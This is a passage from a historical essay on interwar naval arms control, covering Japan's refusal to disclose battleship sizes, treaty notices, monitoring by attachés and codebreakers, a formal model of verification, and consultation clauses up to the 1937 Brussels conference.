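How much Japan's refusal to answer revealed depends on how likely it was to refuse even if it was not building oversized ships. Suppose an official initially thinks it equally likely that Japan is or is not building them, and is sure that a Japan building them would refuse. If an innocent Japan would also refuse four times out of five, the refusal raises the probability that Japan is building them only from 50 to about 56 per cent. If an innocent Japan would refuse one time in five, the probability rises to about 83 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Japan's record suggests the first case, since it had objected to size limits and defended secrecy for more than a year. The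 British deadline, however, suggests the second. Once Britain had announced what it would assume if Japan did not answer, an innocent Japan had a strong reason to answer, because its silence would release two richer countries to build bigger ships.

American officials disagreed over how far they could rely on this inference. The 1936 treaty had an escalator clause, which let a party exceed the limits after notifying the others. Article 25 applied when a country outside the treaty had authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship. Article 26 covered other changes of circumstance but released a government only from its building programme for the current year. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records that the US Navy wanted to use Article 25. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London, thought the government could not certify that Japan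 had authorised, built or acquired such a ship.

In a telegram of 8 March marked "OK F.D.R.", Secretary of State Cordell Hull admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship beyond the limits (Hull, 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). He wrote that Japan's refusal to give information was what affected American security. Hull later accepted Article 25 in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* and proposed saying that the refusal left the treaty powers "no alternative" but to accept the reports, which put Japan's refusal in place of the proof that the clause seemed to require.

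In one private attempt to avoid escalation, the Japanese ambassador in London asked the Foreign Office around the end of February what assurances would make it unnecessary. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reported the tentative answer on 1 March. Japan would have to state that it had not built, was not building and did not at present intend to build ships outside the limits, give its maximum tonnages and gun calibres, and promise due warning of any change. When the ambassador asked about reciprocity and publication, the British saw no objection to giving Japan similar information and no need to publish the figures. These terms came close to a private version of the 1936 notices, but the British were not hopeful, and nothing came of them in time.

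Britain and the United States invoked the escalator clause at the start of April, citing the absence of Japanese assurances, according to The China Mail's *Bigger Battleships* (1938). France, whose inquiries had not established what Japan was building, refused to follow unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons. The Foreign Relations of the United States record of the April talks reports that French delegates in London feared continental European navies would also start building bigger ships without a new ceiling. On 30 June the three governments signed an agreement with a new ceiling of 45,000 tons, documented in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Protocol signed June 30, 1938*.

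The suspicion was correct. Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, with 18.1-inch guns and a standard displacement of about 64,000 tons. Almost five months later, on 1 April 1938, the Press Association's *Navy Strength* reported a warning from Japanese naval circles that Japan would have to build bigger ships if others went above 35,000 tons. Japan's refusal had given the other powers good reason to suspect a ship beyond the limits but no way to estimate its size. The ceiling they chose in response was nearly 20,000 tons below *Yamato*'s displacement.

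Advance notice therefore failed where other governments most needed it, because the one with the most to hide could stay out. Its absence also weakened the rules among the signatories. Once a party escalated under Article 25, it no longer had to wait four months before laying a keel, although it still had to send the particulars first.

### Did governments send and use the notices?

Some evidence suggests that they took the duty seriously. In 1936 a Japanese diplomat called at the State Department about his government's plan to use the 1930 treaty's escalator clause to keep more submarines than the treaty otherwise allowed. Officials drafted a reply and gave it to him during the same visit. According to the memorandum in Foreign Relations of the United States, they did not question Japan's right to keep the submarines and welcomed its plan to invoke the clause. Relations between the two navies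 were already poor, and Japan had given notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, but the submarine plan caused no alarm, probably in part because the submarines were old.

The British note of February 1938 is better evidence of routine use. Britain asked for an answer by 20 February partly because it had to give the other treaty powers its annual programme of intended construction by the end of April. Eden also told the Commons that Britain had kept Germany and the Soviet Union, with which it had similar agreements, fully informed of the approach to Tokyo.

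All of this concerns diplomats and ministers, but the first prediction was about naval staffs. None of these documents shows a staff using a notified figure in its estimate of a foreign fleet. In 1938 the British and Americans relied on rumour and intelligence because Japan had sent them no notice, so we cannot tell from this episode whether their admirals would have believed one.

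## Checking compliance without inspectors

Before 1930 the treaties required official notice of few ships, so navies had to rely mostly on unilateral monitoring, in which a state checks a rival through its own sources, such as embassy officers, newspapers, spies and codebreakers. Cooperative monitoring, which needs the rival's consent, includes inspections and declared data, so the treaty notices were a weak form of it.

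The 1968 U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study reports that none of the naval treaties created a control agency, and that its researchers found no sign that the negotiators had considered one. The second claim is probably a little too strong, because somebody in Washington had evidently thought about inspectors and decided against them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, cite an American judgement that inspection visits "would lose us more by the information we might give out", and a worry that inspectors would reveal too much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines.

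### Attachés, newspapers and shipyards

The powers apparently meant to leave checking compliance to their naval attachés, the officers each navy posted openly to its embassies. An attaché visited the shipyards the host country allowed, read the local press, talked to shipbuilders and other attachés, and reported home. Navies also had intelligence staffs to compile such reports. Munson, in *ONI and the Washington Naval Conference of 1921-1922*, describes how the US Office of Naval Intelligence collected information and prepared papers for the American negotiators.

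Battleships were easy to monitor without inspectors because they were huge, took years to build and were usually built in the open. In 1921 the British expected the Admiralty to hear soon "from one source or another" of a new battleship or submarine. In 1932 the Admiralty thought inspection unnecessary for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. Coe and Vaynman found similar opinions in France and the United States.

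According to the 1968 study, naval officers rarely complained that they had too little information to judge compliance, except about the Pacific islands that Japan governed for the League of Nations. The study infers from this that the admiralties were satisfied with their sources, although it acknowledges that the attachés may have been less satisfied.

The lack of complaints is thin evidence, because a navy that did not suspect cheating had no reason to complain. The study also concedes that Alfred Vagts's history of military attachés does not explain how they worked as treaty monitors. Attachés could also get the main fact right but the size wrong, as those in Tokyo did when they underestimated the *Yamato*.

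### What the codebreakers read

During the Washington conference, American codebreakers read the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation and learned the lowest ratio that Japan would accept. This helped Hughes hold out for 60 per cent. The historian John Ferris, in a commentary published with Webster's *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*, doubts that the codebreaking decided the outcome. The Americans were in a strong position anyway, and The New York Times had guessed where Japan would give way.

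As host in 1930, Britain had the same advantage, and it had better codebreakers. Its Government Code and Cypher School was producing about 300 decrypted diplomatic messages a month, and its special file on the London conference holds 397. The British could read American ciphers only in part, and the French and Italians sent many of their important papers by diplomatic bag. But the British could read nearly all the Japanese traffic, including messages that the delegation's civilian and naval members hid from each other.

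Slow decryption was a problem. The British took five days to decrypt a telegram of 14 March in which the Japanese delegation urged Tokyo to accept the compromise on offer. They read a telegram of 8 February five weeks late, when the negotiation had moved on. In it, the Japanese navy's headquarters had proposed steering the talks towards failure if Britain and America would not make concessions.

Robert Craigie, Britain's chief negotiator, used what the decrypts showed to devise a formula under which the United States would delay building three of its eighteen large cruisers. In practice, this gave Japan almost 70 per cent of American strength while the treaty lasted, without a formal right to that ratio.

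The decrypts concerned bargaining and showed the British what Japan would accept. Webster and the accompanying commentators give no instance of a decrypt revealing whether a finished cruiser was overweight. Ferris thinks good diplomatic intelligence can help reassure a government that nothing unpleasant is going on unseen. But it can also alarm a government. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald wrote in his diary that the French "have been conspiring against us!" after intercepts showed French delegates urging Japan to refuse tight limits on submarines.

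Codebreaking also did damage when it came to light. In 1931 Herbert Yardley, who had led the American codebreakers, published a book about their success at the Washington conference. In Ferris's view the disclosure discredited the 1922 agreement in Japan and cast doubt on the competence and patriotism of the liberals who had supported naval limits. Secret monitoring always carries this risk, unlike agreed inspections.

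### When is watching from outside enough?

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that might secretly arm and one that watches it. In each period, the watcher offers terms on whatever the two are disputing. If the other state accepts, it then decides whether to invest in new arms. Under an arms control agreement, that state gets better terms by promising not to invest. If the watcher detects an investment, the agreement ends and the two act as they would have without it, which may mean an arms race or a war.

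An agreement without inspectors is possible if, and only if,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one. It lies between 0 and 1.
- λ is the chance that one period of investment produces the new arms.
- τ is the chance that the watcher, using only its own means, detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
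- S is the surplus from the agreement: the total value of peace without arming, less what the two states would get between them if they had no agreement.
- k is the cost of investing for one period.
- W is what the arming state can expect once it has the new arms.
- V is what it would get if the agreement collapsed before it had them.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from having the arms minus the cost of trying to get them. The left-hand side is the cheat's expected loss. S is the largest reward the watcher can offer for good behaviour, and the bracket in front of it is the probability that the cheat forfeits that reward. The cheat forfeits it if the attempt succeeds, because the model assumes that everyone learns of a success at once, or if the attempt fails and the watcher detects it.

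Suppose that δ is 0.95, k is 0.2, S is 3 and W − V is 10, all invented figures. If arming is slow, with λ at 0.05, the temptation is 0.95 × 0.05 × 10 − 0.2, or 0.275. The expected loss is 2.85 × (0.05 + 0.95τ), which reaches 0.275 when τ is about 0.049. The watcher therefore needs only a 5 per cent chance of detecting cheating in each period to deter it. At that rate, a state that kept cheating would have a slightly less than even chance of being caught before it succeeded.

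The requirement rises quickly as arming gets faster:

| Chance that arming succeeds in one period (λ) | Chance of detection needed in each period (τ) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 90% |
| 50% | none is high enough |

In the last row, the temptation is 4.55, while the expected loss is only 2.85 even if detection is certain. With these values, the limit on λ is about 0.32. But this row fits the model's assumptions poorly. Coe and Vaynman assume that periods are short enough to keep λ and k small, whereas a λ of one half describes a rival that can finish arming before the watcher has had time to react. In their online appendix, they use this assumption to prove that some level of detection short of certainty is always enough.

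The size of the prize, W − V, also matters. If λ is 0.05 and W − V is 4 instead of 10, the expected gain from cheating is 0.19 and the cost is 0.2, so cheating isn't worth the money even if nobody is watching.

A state that cannot verify compliance by its own means can ask to inspect. But inspectors checking that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. In the model, this transparency–security trade-off sets two limits on how open the inspected state can be. It must be open enough for the other side to detect cheating, but closed enough that the other side does better by keeping the agreement than by exploiting what it has learned. If detecting cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, the two sides cannot reach an agreement.

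Better inspection methods can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union rejected "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles. For the 1987 treaty, American officials devised a sensor to distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones as they left a missile factory, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

### Why warships and not aircraft or armies

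On this account the powers could limit battleships because a navy would see a rival cheating in time to respond.

Armies and air forces were harder to check than navies. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly from trained civilians, and British officials remarked in 1921 that any German man of military age was a potential soldier. Factories that made airliners could soon make bombers. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could check where the civilian industry ended and the military one began. Monitoring computing for AI is difficult for the same reason.

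Inspectors could have helped with both. Allied commissions supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919, and Coe and Vaynman cite British and French papers that treat this supervision as effective. But Britain would not accept inspectors at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only while other countries did not know it. Britain had also guaranteed France against German attack in the Locarno treaty of 1925, and ministers feared the guarantee would lose its value if inspectors showed the French how little Britain had to fight with. France insisted on inspections, and the powers never agreed on limits for land or air forces.

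The documents fit the theory well on this point, but cruisers fit it less well. They also took years to build in known yards, and if the British could expect to hear of a new submarine, they could surely expect to hear of a 10,000-ton cruiser. The model implies an agreement wherever watching from outside is good enough, yet the powers did not agree to limit cruiser numbers until 1930. Visibility seems to have made agreements possible, but governments still had to want the same limit.

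### Japan's closed islands

Japan took the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana islands from Germany in 1914 and later governed them under a "C" mandate from the League of Nations. In the League's words, a government could administer territories in this class "as integral portions of its territory". American officers suspected for years that Japan was secretly fortifying the islands.

The 1968 study mistakenly treats this as a possible breach of Article XIX of the 1922 naval treaty, the non-fortification clause. The Japanese territories named in the article included the Kurile and Bonin islands and Formosa, but not the mandated islands. The article also covered any islands Japan might acquire later, but Japan had held the mandate since 1920. The ban on fortifying the mandated islands, which included the Carolines, came from Article 4 of the League of Nations mandate. Under a separate agreement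 in February 1922, Japan owed that obligation to the United States as well.

The League's Mandates Commission read Japan's annual reports and questioned its representative in Geneva, but it could not send anyone to inspect the islands. In November 1934, according to the newspaper report *Pacific Islands*, members asked about claims that Japan had closed certain harbours to foreign ships and refused to let American astronomers observe an eclipse there. The representative, Ito, called these claims tendentious. When members asked why Japan was building a large aerodrome on Saipan, he replied that aircraft there would study the atmosphere and the fisheries. Even if this was true, bombers could use the same runway. This overlap between civil and military use had already defeated limits on aviation, and few foreigners could visit the islands to see how the aerodrome was used.

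The United States tried to set an example. *Before Pearl Harbour*, a wartime press report on State Department papers, describes how the United States had long admitted two Japanese ships to closed ports in Alaska and the Aleutians to show that it had not fortified them. In 1936 Ambassador Grew asked Japan to let American destroyers visit closed ports in the mandated islands. The Japanese Foreign Office did not answer this or later requests, and Washington eventually stopped asking.

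Japan was probably not fortifying the islands while the naval treaties were in force, but it began to do so soon afterwards. The 1968 study found that Japanese records did not support the rumours of fortification in the late 1920s and the 1930s, but this finding is too favourable to Japan for the end of the 1930s. In November 1939 the Japanese navy put a new Fourth Fleet in charge of garrisons and fortifications in the islands, and over the next two years it prepared them as bases.

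Japan could have had reasons to turn visitors away even if it had little to hide. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar case in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors, largely because their visits to palaces and security offices could help American-backed plots against Saddam Hussein. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Japan may likewise have wanted to conceal how poorly it had defended the islands, or which harbours it hoped to use in a war. This is a guess, but such motives make a refusal weak evidence of cheating.

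The evidence that Japan was secretly fortifying the islands was weak, but according to the 1968 study, the belief that it was doing so helped persuade American officials that Japan would not honour any treaty. Officers who had at first scorned inspection came to want it.

### Ships heavier than declared

In 1932 the Admiralty accepted that spies and attachés would miss a small excess of tonnage, but thought a large one would be "readily detected". The 1968 study concluded that the signatories appeared to have honoured all the naval treaties. It also found no support for the charge, made at the Nuremberg trials, that Germany had built capital ships larger than it had agreed with Britain.

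The weights of the finished ships contradict this verdict. Italy declared its four *Zara*-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, but they displaced between 11,000 and 12,000. Japan declared the cruiser *Mogami* at 8,500 tons and built it at about 11,000. Germany declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, and it displaced nearly 42,000.

Some of the excess weight came from miscalculation. Designers in every navy struggled to fit 8-inch guns, adequate armour and high speed into 10,000 tons, and they often learned a ship's true weight only when it was nearly complete. Even so, these governments did not correct the declared figures. Understating tonnage also helped Japan because the 1930 treaty capped the total tonnage of its lighter cruisers. By understating each of the four *Mogami*-class ships by about 2,500 tons, Japan saved roughly 10,000 tons of its allowance, more than enough on paper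 for another ship of the same declared size.

The *Bismarck* also casts doubt on the Admiralty's confidence. British naval intelligence seems to have accepted the German figure until well into the war, despite an excess of almost a fifth. If so, a naval staff based its estimate on notified data, as the first prediction requires, and the data misled it.

The model assumes that everyone finds out once an attempt to arm has succeeded, so it does not cover this kind of cheating. An overweight cruiser could join the fleet and serve for years under its declared tonnage. An agreement can survive a good deal of such cheating because the injured party does not know about it. Extra weight generally meant thicker armour or more powerful engines, which would matter a lot if two ships met in battle but did not give the owner another ship. The limits on battleship numbers, which a foreign observer could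 check, held up much better than the limits on size.

### Why some agreements settle for little

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) asks why some arms agreements have strict inspections while others rely on little more than self-reporting. Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713 and looks for the answer in domestic political upheaval, such as a change of leader or mass protest, which makes foreign governments less sure of what they knew about the country.

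How a government responds to new uncertainty about a rival depends on what it believed before. A government that was 90 per cent sure the rival would show restraint would have been content with an informal understanding. If upheaval in the rival country reduces that confidence towards 50 per cent, the government will want a written agreement with some light exchange of information. Vaynman calls this hedging, and the book's example is the 1999 Lahore agreement between India and Pakistan. A government that was 90 per cent sure the rival would cheat would have seen no point in an agreement. If its confidence also falls towards 50 per cent, an agreement becomes worth trying, but only with intrusive monitoring in case the rival does cheat. Vaynman calls this risking, and the book's example is the 1987 missile treaty.

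Vaynman does not use the naval treaties as a case study, and they fit the theory only in part. Britain and the United States look like hedgers. Neither expected to fight the other, Harding had replaced Wilson in March 1921, and they settled for a treaty with very light reporting. The United States and Japan do not fit this pattern, because their navies planned for war against each other. By this reasoning, they should have demanded inspectors or signed nothing. Japan did suffer a political shock when an assassin killed Prime Minister Hara Takashi eight days before the conference opened, but it had already agreed to attend. Coe and Vaynman's earlier explanation, that each side could already see enough of the other's battleships to check compliance, works better for this pair.

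The theory helps explain an odd finding in the 1968 study, that violations were more common where inspection was most elaborate. Germany, under Allied inspectors, broke its arms limits far more often than the naval powers broke theirs. The study attributes this to the victors having imposed Germany's terms, whereas the naval powers had negotiated their own. Expectations probably mattered too, since the Allies sent inspectors to Germany because they thought it would cheat. The comparison therefore provides very little evidence about whether inspectors deter cheating.

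### Where the transparency came from

Much of the information needed to check compliance was available before the treaties. In 1921, when no treaty required countries to report on their navies, the Admiralty could forecast how many modern capital ships its rivals would have, and the Americans knew how far Japan had got with its eight-eight plan.

The 1922 treaty made such knowledge easier to act on because it listed the permitted battleships and halted the building of new ones, so almost any new battleship hull was a breach. An attaché could recognise the breach from the street, without estimating the ship's tonnage. Once the halt ended, after 1936, a new battleship was a breach only if it was too big, and observers judged size badly.

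## Consultation clauses: a duty to talk, not to act

A government that suspected a breach of the naval treaty could ask the other parties to talk, but it could not send inspectors or go to a court. A consultation clause obliges governments to confer when a stated situation arises and leaves each free to decide what to do next.

Suppose an outside power had seized the Philippines in 1925. An ally of the United States would have had to fight. So would a guarantor of the islands, since a guarantor promises to defend a particular territory or frontier. An arbitration treaty would have required the two sides to submit the dispute to a judge and accept the ruling. Britain, Japan and France had promised only to consult, so they would have had to discuss the matter with Washington but could then have done nothing.

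### The clauses

*Washington Conference Resolutions, 1921*, printed in the Directory and Chronicle (1922), gives the text of the Four-Power Treaty that Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, an American delegate, made public in December 1921. The text of the Nine-Power Treaty is in the World and Japan Database's *Treaty Between The Nine Powers Concerning China* (1922). The naval clauses come from the texts in Foreign Relations of the United States and on NavWeaps.

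| Clause | When it applies | What the parties must do |
|---|---|---|
| Four-Power Treaty, Article I | Diplomacy fails to settle a dispute between parties over their Pacific islands | Hold a joint conference of all four |
| Four-Power Treaty, Article II | An outside power threatens those islands | Communicate "fully and frankly" about joint or separate measures |
| Nine-Power Treaty, Article VII | Any party thinks a situation in China involves the treaty and needs discussion | "Full and frank communication" among the powers concerned |
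| 1922 naval treaty, Article XXI | A party thinks changed circumstances affect its naval security | Hold a conference if that party asks |
| Same article | The treaty has been in force for eight years | Hold a conference on technical developments |
| 1922 naval treaty, Article XXII | A party at war suspends its obligations | The others consult on temporary changes, and all confer after the war |
| 1922 naval treaty, Article XXIII | A party gives notice to end the treaty | Hold a conference within a year |
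| 1930 naval treaty, Article 21 | A party increases its tonnage because of building by a power outside the three-power limits | The others "advise with each other" |
| 1930 naval treaty, Article 23 | The year 1935 | Hold a conference to frame a new treaty |

Article VII of the Nine-Power Treaty does not mention a conference, so an exchange of letters would satisfy it. But any one government could invoke the article just by stating an opinion.

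None of these meetings could impose a decision. A conference under Article XXI could amend the naval treaty only by mutual agreement, so one government could block any change. If wartime consultation under Article XXII failed, each remaining party could suspend its own obligations.

Under Article 21 of the 1930 treaty, Britain, the United States and Japan had a duty to confer only after all three had gained the right to build more. If Britain had answered a French destroyer programme by raising its own limit from 150,000 tons to 165,000, the United States could have done the same, and Japan could have gone from 105,500 to about 116,000.

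### The end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance

Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902. Under the 1911 version of the alliance, each promised to fight beside the other if an unprovoked attack drew it into a war over its territory or special interests in East Asia or India. Neither had to fight a country with which it had a general arbitration treaty, an exception meant to avoid a war with the United States. But the American Senate did not approve the arbitration treaty that Britain had negotiated. A statement in Hansard (1921) cited instead a peace commission treaty of 1914, which Britain and the United States had ratified, though American admirals might reasonably have wanted a firmer guarantee.

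Capistrano (2022), in *Far Eastern questions*, uses British archives to explain why London wanted to replace its alliance with Japan. The alliance angered the Americans but gave Britain some influence over Japan, because it recognised Japan as the equal of the European powers and protected it from isolation. Foreign Office advisers hoped to keep these advantages in an agreement between Britain, Japan and the United States. They also saw that the United States would never accept military commitments, and that without them an alliance "becomes merely a declaration of policy".

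Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, wrote a draft on the voyage to Washington and gave it to Hughes on 11 November 1921. Under the draft, Britain, Japan and the United States would respect one another's territories in the region and consult if another power threatened them. Any two could form a defensive alliance, provided they told the third. The final treaty added France and dropped the provision for new alliances.

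Historians disagree about how much Balfour wanted that provision. According to Akira Iriye, he hoped to keep the alliance's military side, and the Japanese delegate Shidehara Kijūrō removed it. Capistrano thinks Balfour included it mainly to keep Japan from feeling abandoned by its ally, and was ready to drop the provision. But Balfour's own list of aims included leaving Britain free to renew the alliance if Germany or Russia threatened Japan again, so the provision was probably more than a courtesy, even if he did not expect the Americans to accept it.

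Balfour also put China in a separate treaty. This kept the Pacific agreement small and protected it from quarrels over the "open door", the principle that all countries should have equal access to trade in China. But it also left China, where the powers were most likely to clash, outside the promise of a joint conference. Harding (1922), in *Message of President Harding to the Senate, March 8, 1922*, confirmed that the Four-Power Treaty "does not refer to China".

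The alliance ended when the new treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, the date given in UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Japan, and the United States* (1921).

### How the signatories read the promise

The Four-Power Treaty gave Britain a polite way to leave its alliance with Japan, which had become awkward. Japan lost a promise of military help and got only a promise of consultation in return. The Harvard Crimson's *Maltreating the Treaty* still judged that Japan had clearly gained in prestige and in the security of its islands. But the Foreign Office had noted before the conference that the alliance was becoming more popular in Japan as relations with America worsened, so many Japanese may have felt its loss more than these gains.

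Tokyo also had its own reading of the principles on China. According to Hattori, the cabinet of Hara Takashi was itself willing to propose general principles such as the open door, but wanted to protect Japan's existing interests by keeping concrete disputes out of the discussion. A government with that aim could sign a treaty of principles without expecting to answer questions about Manchuria.

American senators worried that the Four-Power Treaty promised too much. They approved it in March 1922 by 67 votes to 27, four more than the required two-thirds. Westcott, in *Notes on International Affairs from March 5 to April 5*, records that before the vote they added Frank Brandegee's reservation that it contained "no commitment to armed force, no alliance, no obligation to join in any defense". The French premier, Raymond Poincaré, then planned a similar reservation, since he saw no reason for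 France to accept obligations that another signatory had refused.

Senator Borah suspected a secret understanding with Britain. He quoted a New York lawyer, Paul Cravath, who had said that American delegates told him the two countries could count on each other in future emergencies, and that their combined fleets would dominate Japan. Cravath later denied citing the delegates, and Harding denied any such understanding. A Japanese naval officer reading Cravath's remarks would still have had more cause for alarm than Borah did.

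The Nine-Power Treaty caused no such trouble, and the Senate approved it by 66 votes to none, according to Voteview's *67th Congress > Senate > Vote 295* (1922). Senator Oscar Underwood, who had helped negotiate it, agreed that nobody would have to use force against a violator, but expected the moral pressure of the other signatories to carry great weight.

### Why a promise to talk might reassure

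A duty to confer gives a worried government somewhere to take a complaint before it orders ships or moves troops. The other signatories cannot easily dismiss the complaint as meddling, because they have agreed to hear it. They may also learn of a rival's grievance while there is still time to address it, and a government that expects such a warning has less reason to prepare for surprises.

A consultative pact can also include a rival. The Anglo-Japanese alliance made its members safer and the United States less safe, a simple case of the security dilemma. The Four-Power Treaty included all three countries and did not oblige any member to fight another. But much of the reassurance it gave came from ending the alliance, which Lodge considered the treaty's most important feature. The promise to consult helped mainly by making the end of the alliance acceptable to Japan.

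The obvious objection is that the clauses oblige nobody to act after the talks, and that the government causing the trouble can refuse to attend. A meeting may also show an aggressor how divided the others are. Victor Wellesley of the Foreign Office warned before the Washington conference that the powers' conflict of aims was still "to a certain extent veiled", and that failure would leave them with open animosity. This kind of worry proved justified at the Geneva naval talks of 1927.

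### China in the mid-1920s

The Nine-Power Treaty did not take effect until 5 August 1925, three and a half years after the powers signed it. Police under British command shot Chinese demonstrators in Shanghai on 30 May 1925, setting off strikes and boycotts across the country, but the signatories did not yet have a legal duty to confer under Article VII. Iriye, as summarised by Capistrano, calls the years 1922 to 1925 a "lost opportunity" for cooperation in China.

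The powers met in Beijing in October 1925 to discuss Chinese tariffs, as a separate Washington treaty on customs required, but the conference broke up in 1926 without a new treaty. In March 1927 Nationalist soldiers attacked foreigners in Nanjing, and British and American warships shelled the city. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy consulted and sent China matching notes in April. They then disagreed about sanctions, and each made its own settlement with the Chinese government.

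No power seems to have formally invoked Article VII in these disputes. The governments already talked through their diplomats in China, so the clause added little. In the Nanjing case, consultation did produce a common statement among powers with similar complaints, but their agreement ended when they had to decide what to do if China refused.

### Manchuria and Shanghai, 1931–1932

Japanese troops began seizing Manchuria on 18 September 1931. Two days later, according to the U.S. Department of State's *List of Papers*, the Chinese delegate in Geneva told an American consul that he preferred action under the "Four-Power Pacific Treaty" or the Kellogg Pact, the 1928 treaty renouncing war. China had not signed the Four-Power Treaty and was not covered by it. The delegate or the consul may have meant the Nine-Power Treaty.

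Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, at first supported the League of Nations and held the Nine-Power Treaty in reserve. On 7 January 1932 he told China and Japan that the United States would not recognise any agreement between them that damaged American treaty rights or broke the Kellogg Pact, and he hoped the other Nine-Power signatories would take similar action. The State Department's list of papers for that month records their answers. Britain only asked Japan to confirm that it would keep Manchuria open to trade. France agreed with the principles but sent no similar note, and the Netherlands thought such a note inadvisable. Belgium preferred to work with the League, while Italy asked to join any joint action.

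China, then under attack, asked the United States on 8 January what it thought of a conference of the signatories. The United States, which had hosted the Washington conference, discouraged the idea. The State Department said it saw no immediate occasion for a conference, and repeated this on 27 January.

Fighting spread to Shanghai the next day. On 1 February Stimson and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, agreed by telephone on five terms for ending it, according to the transcript in Foreign Relations of the United States. The last was prompt progress in negotiations. Japan had asked Britain, France and the United States for help, but when they offered it, Japan refused because it would not let outsiders even observe talks about Manchuria. On 8 February a Japanese official proposed demilitarised zones around China's main commercial cities. He admitted that this would violate the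 Nine-Power Treaty, but said the treaty had proved ineffective over ten years.

Stimson quoted this remark in his draft of a joint statement under Article VII, in which the signatories would protest against the fighting at Shanghai and refuse to recognise anything Japan gained by violating the treaties. He sent the draft to Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Trans-Atlantic Telephone Conversation* shows the British government growing more cautious and wanting the League to protest first. Twelve members of the League Council appealed to Japan on 16 February. Two days later, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Trans-Atlantic Telephone Conversation* (1932), Stimson said that he had rewritten the draft to meet all of Simon's suggestions, and that at least Britain and the United States ought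 to act together.

They did not issue the joint statement. Within a week Stimson published his views as a letter to Senator Borah. In its most pointed passage, included in Teaching American History's *Letter to Senator Borah, Committee on Foreign Relations*, he wrote that America had given up its lead in battleships and left Guam and the Philippines without further fortification partly because of the promises in the Nine-Power Treaty. He was hinting that if Japan discarded one Washington treaty, the United States might reconsider the others.

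In March the League Assembly adopted the policy of non-recognition, and in May China and Japan signed a truce at Shanghai with help from foreign diplomats. Japan kept Manchuria. Article VII had let Stimson object as a party to the treaty, but it did not lead to a conference or a joint protest with Britain.

### Brussels, 1937

Full-scale war between Japan and China began in July 1937, and this time the signatories did hold a conference. Davis (1937) records in *Report of the United States Delegate to the Conference at Brussels* that Belgium sent the invitations expressly under Article VII, at Britain's request and with American approval. Every party to the Nine-Power Treaty except Japan accepted. Belgium also invited two governments outside the treaty, the Soviet Union, which attended, and Germany, which declined.

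The League and the United States had already condemned Japan's conduct, which Davis thought made the task harder. A press cable from Tokyo, reproduced by Papers Past, reports Japan's second refusal on 12 November. Japan claimed to be acting in self-defence, outside the treaty's scope, and said it could not attend a conference under a treaty that others accused it of violating. The argument is self-serving, but it points to a real difficulty with clauses like Article VII. Governments usually invoke them when they think someone has broken the treaty, so the accused may expect the consultation to be a trial.

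Davis's instructions did not provide for putting pressure on Japan, though they did not forbid discussing it once mediation had failed. President Franklin Roosevelt told him that some practical way must be found to stop Japan's conquests. Roosevelt suggested inviting Japan to the conference repeatedly and keeping the meeting going long enough to influence public opinion.

The conference lasted three weeks. On 15 November the delegates declared that the war concerned every party to the treaty and asked what common attitude they should take towards a government that denied this. Italy voted against the declaration, and Norway, Sweden and Denmark abstained, though they supported its principles, according to ibiblio's *Declaration Adopted by the Conference at Brussels On November 15, 1937* (1937). In the closing text, ibiblio's *Declaration Adopted by the Conference at Brussels On November 24,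 1937* (1937), the delegates reaffirmed the treaty, urged both sides to stop fighting and suspended their sittings. They announced no measures against Japan. The chairman or any two members could recall the conference, but it never met again.

Davis dated his report 16 December, three days after Japanese troops captured Nanjing. The first two achievements he listed were the exchange of views among nineteen governments and the demonstration that Japan was unwilling to use conciliation. The exchange may have helped governments that would later have to decide whether to resist Japan together. The demonstration was less useful, since Japan had already refused outside involvement over Manchuria five years earlier.

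### When a duty to confer brings both sides to the table

Japan did attend the naval conference that followed its notice of 29 December 1934. Article XXIII required the parties to meet within a year of the notice, and the conference opened in London on 9 December 1935. Japan had a reason to attend because it wanted the other powers to agree to naval equality. In China it wanted them to stay out, and attending a conference on China would have conceded that they had a right to be involved.

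The Shanghai fighting fits the same explanation. Japan accepted foreign help with a truce there, where a long battle amid foreign businesses could have drawn in other powers, but refused any outside part in talks about Manchuria. Governments with conflicting aims can still use a conference to settle the part of a dispute that both want to end, but a duty to attend does little to make them want to end it.

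The naval clauses also give little support to the third prediction, that governments would take disputes to a conference before responding with new ships. The 1927 Geneva talks came from an American invitation, and no party seems to have used its right under Article XXI to demand a conference because a rival's building threatened it. The eight-year technical review was due in August 1931, but by then the powers had met in London and signed the 1930 treaty. The 1935 conference met on time but could not keep Japan in the treaty system.

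## Geneva 1927: a conference that increased distrust

When delegates from the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva on 20 June 1927, the conference seemed to have a good chance of easing their rivalry. All three governments hoped to spend less on warships, and Britain and the United States had no serious territorial dispute. The delegates learned a good deal about one another's aims, but most of it was unwelcome. The conference ended on 4 August without a treaty, and within nine months American naval planners were asking for urgent work on plans for a war with Britain.

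### The dispute over cruisers

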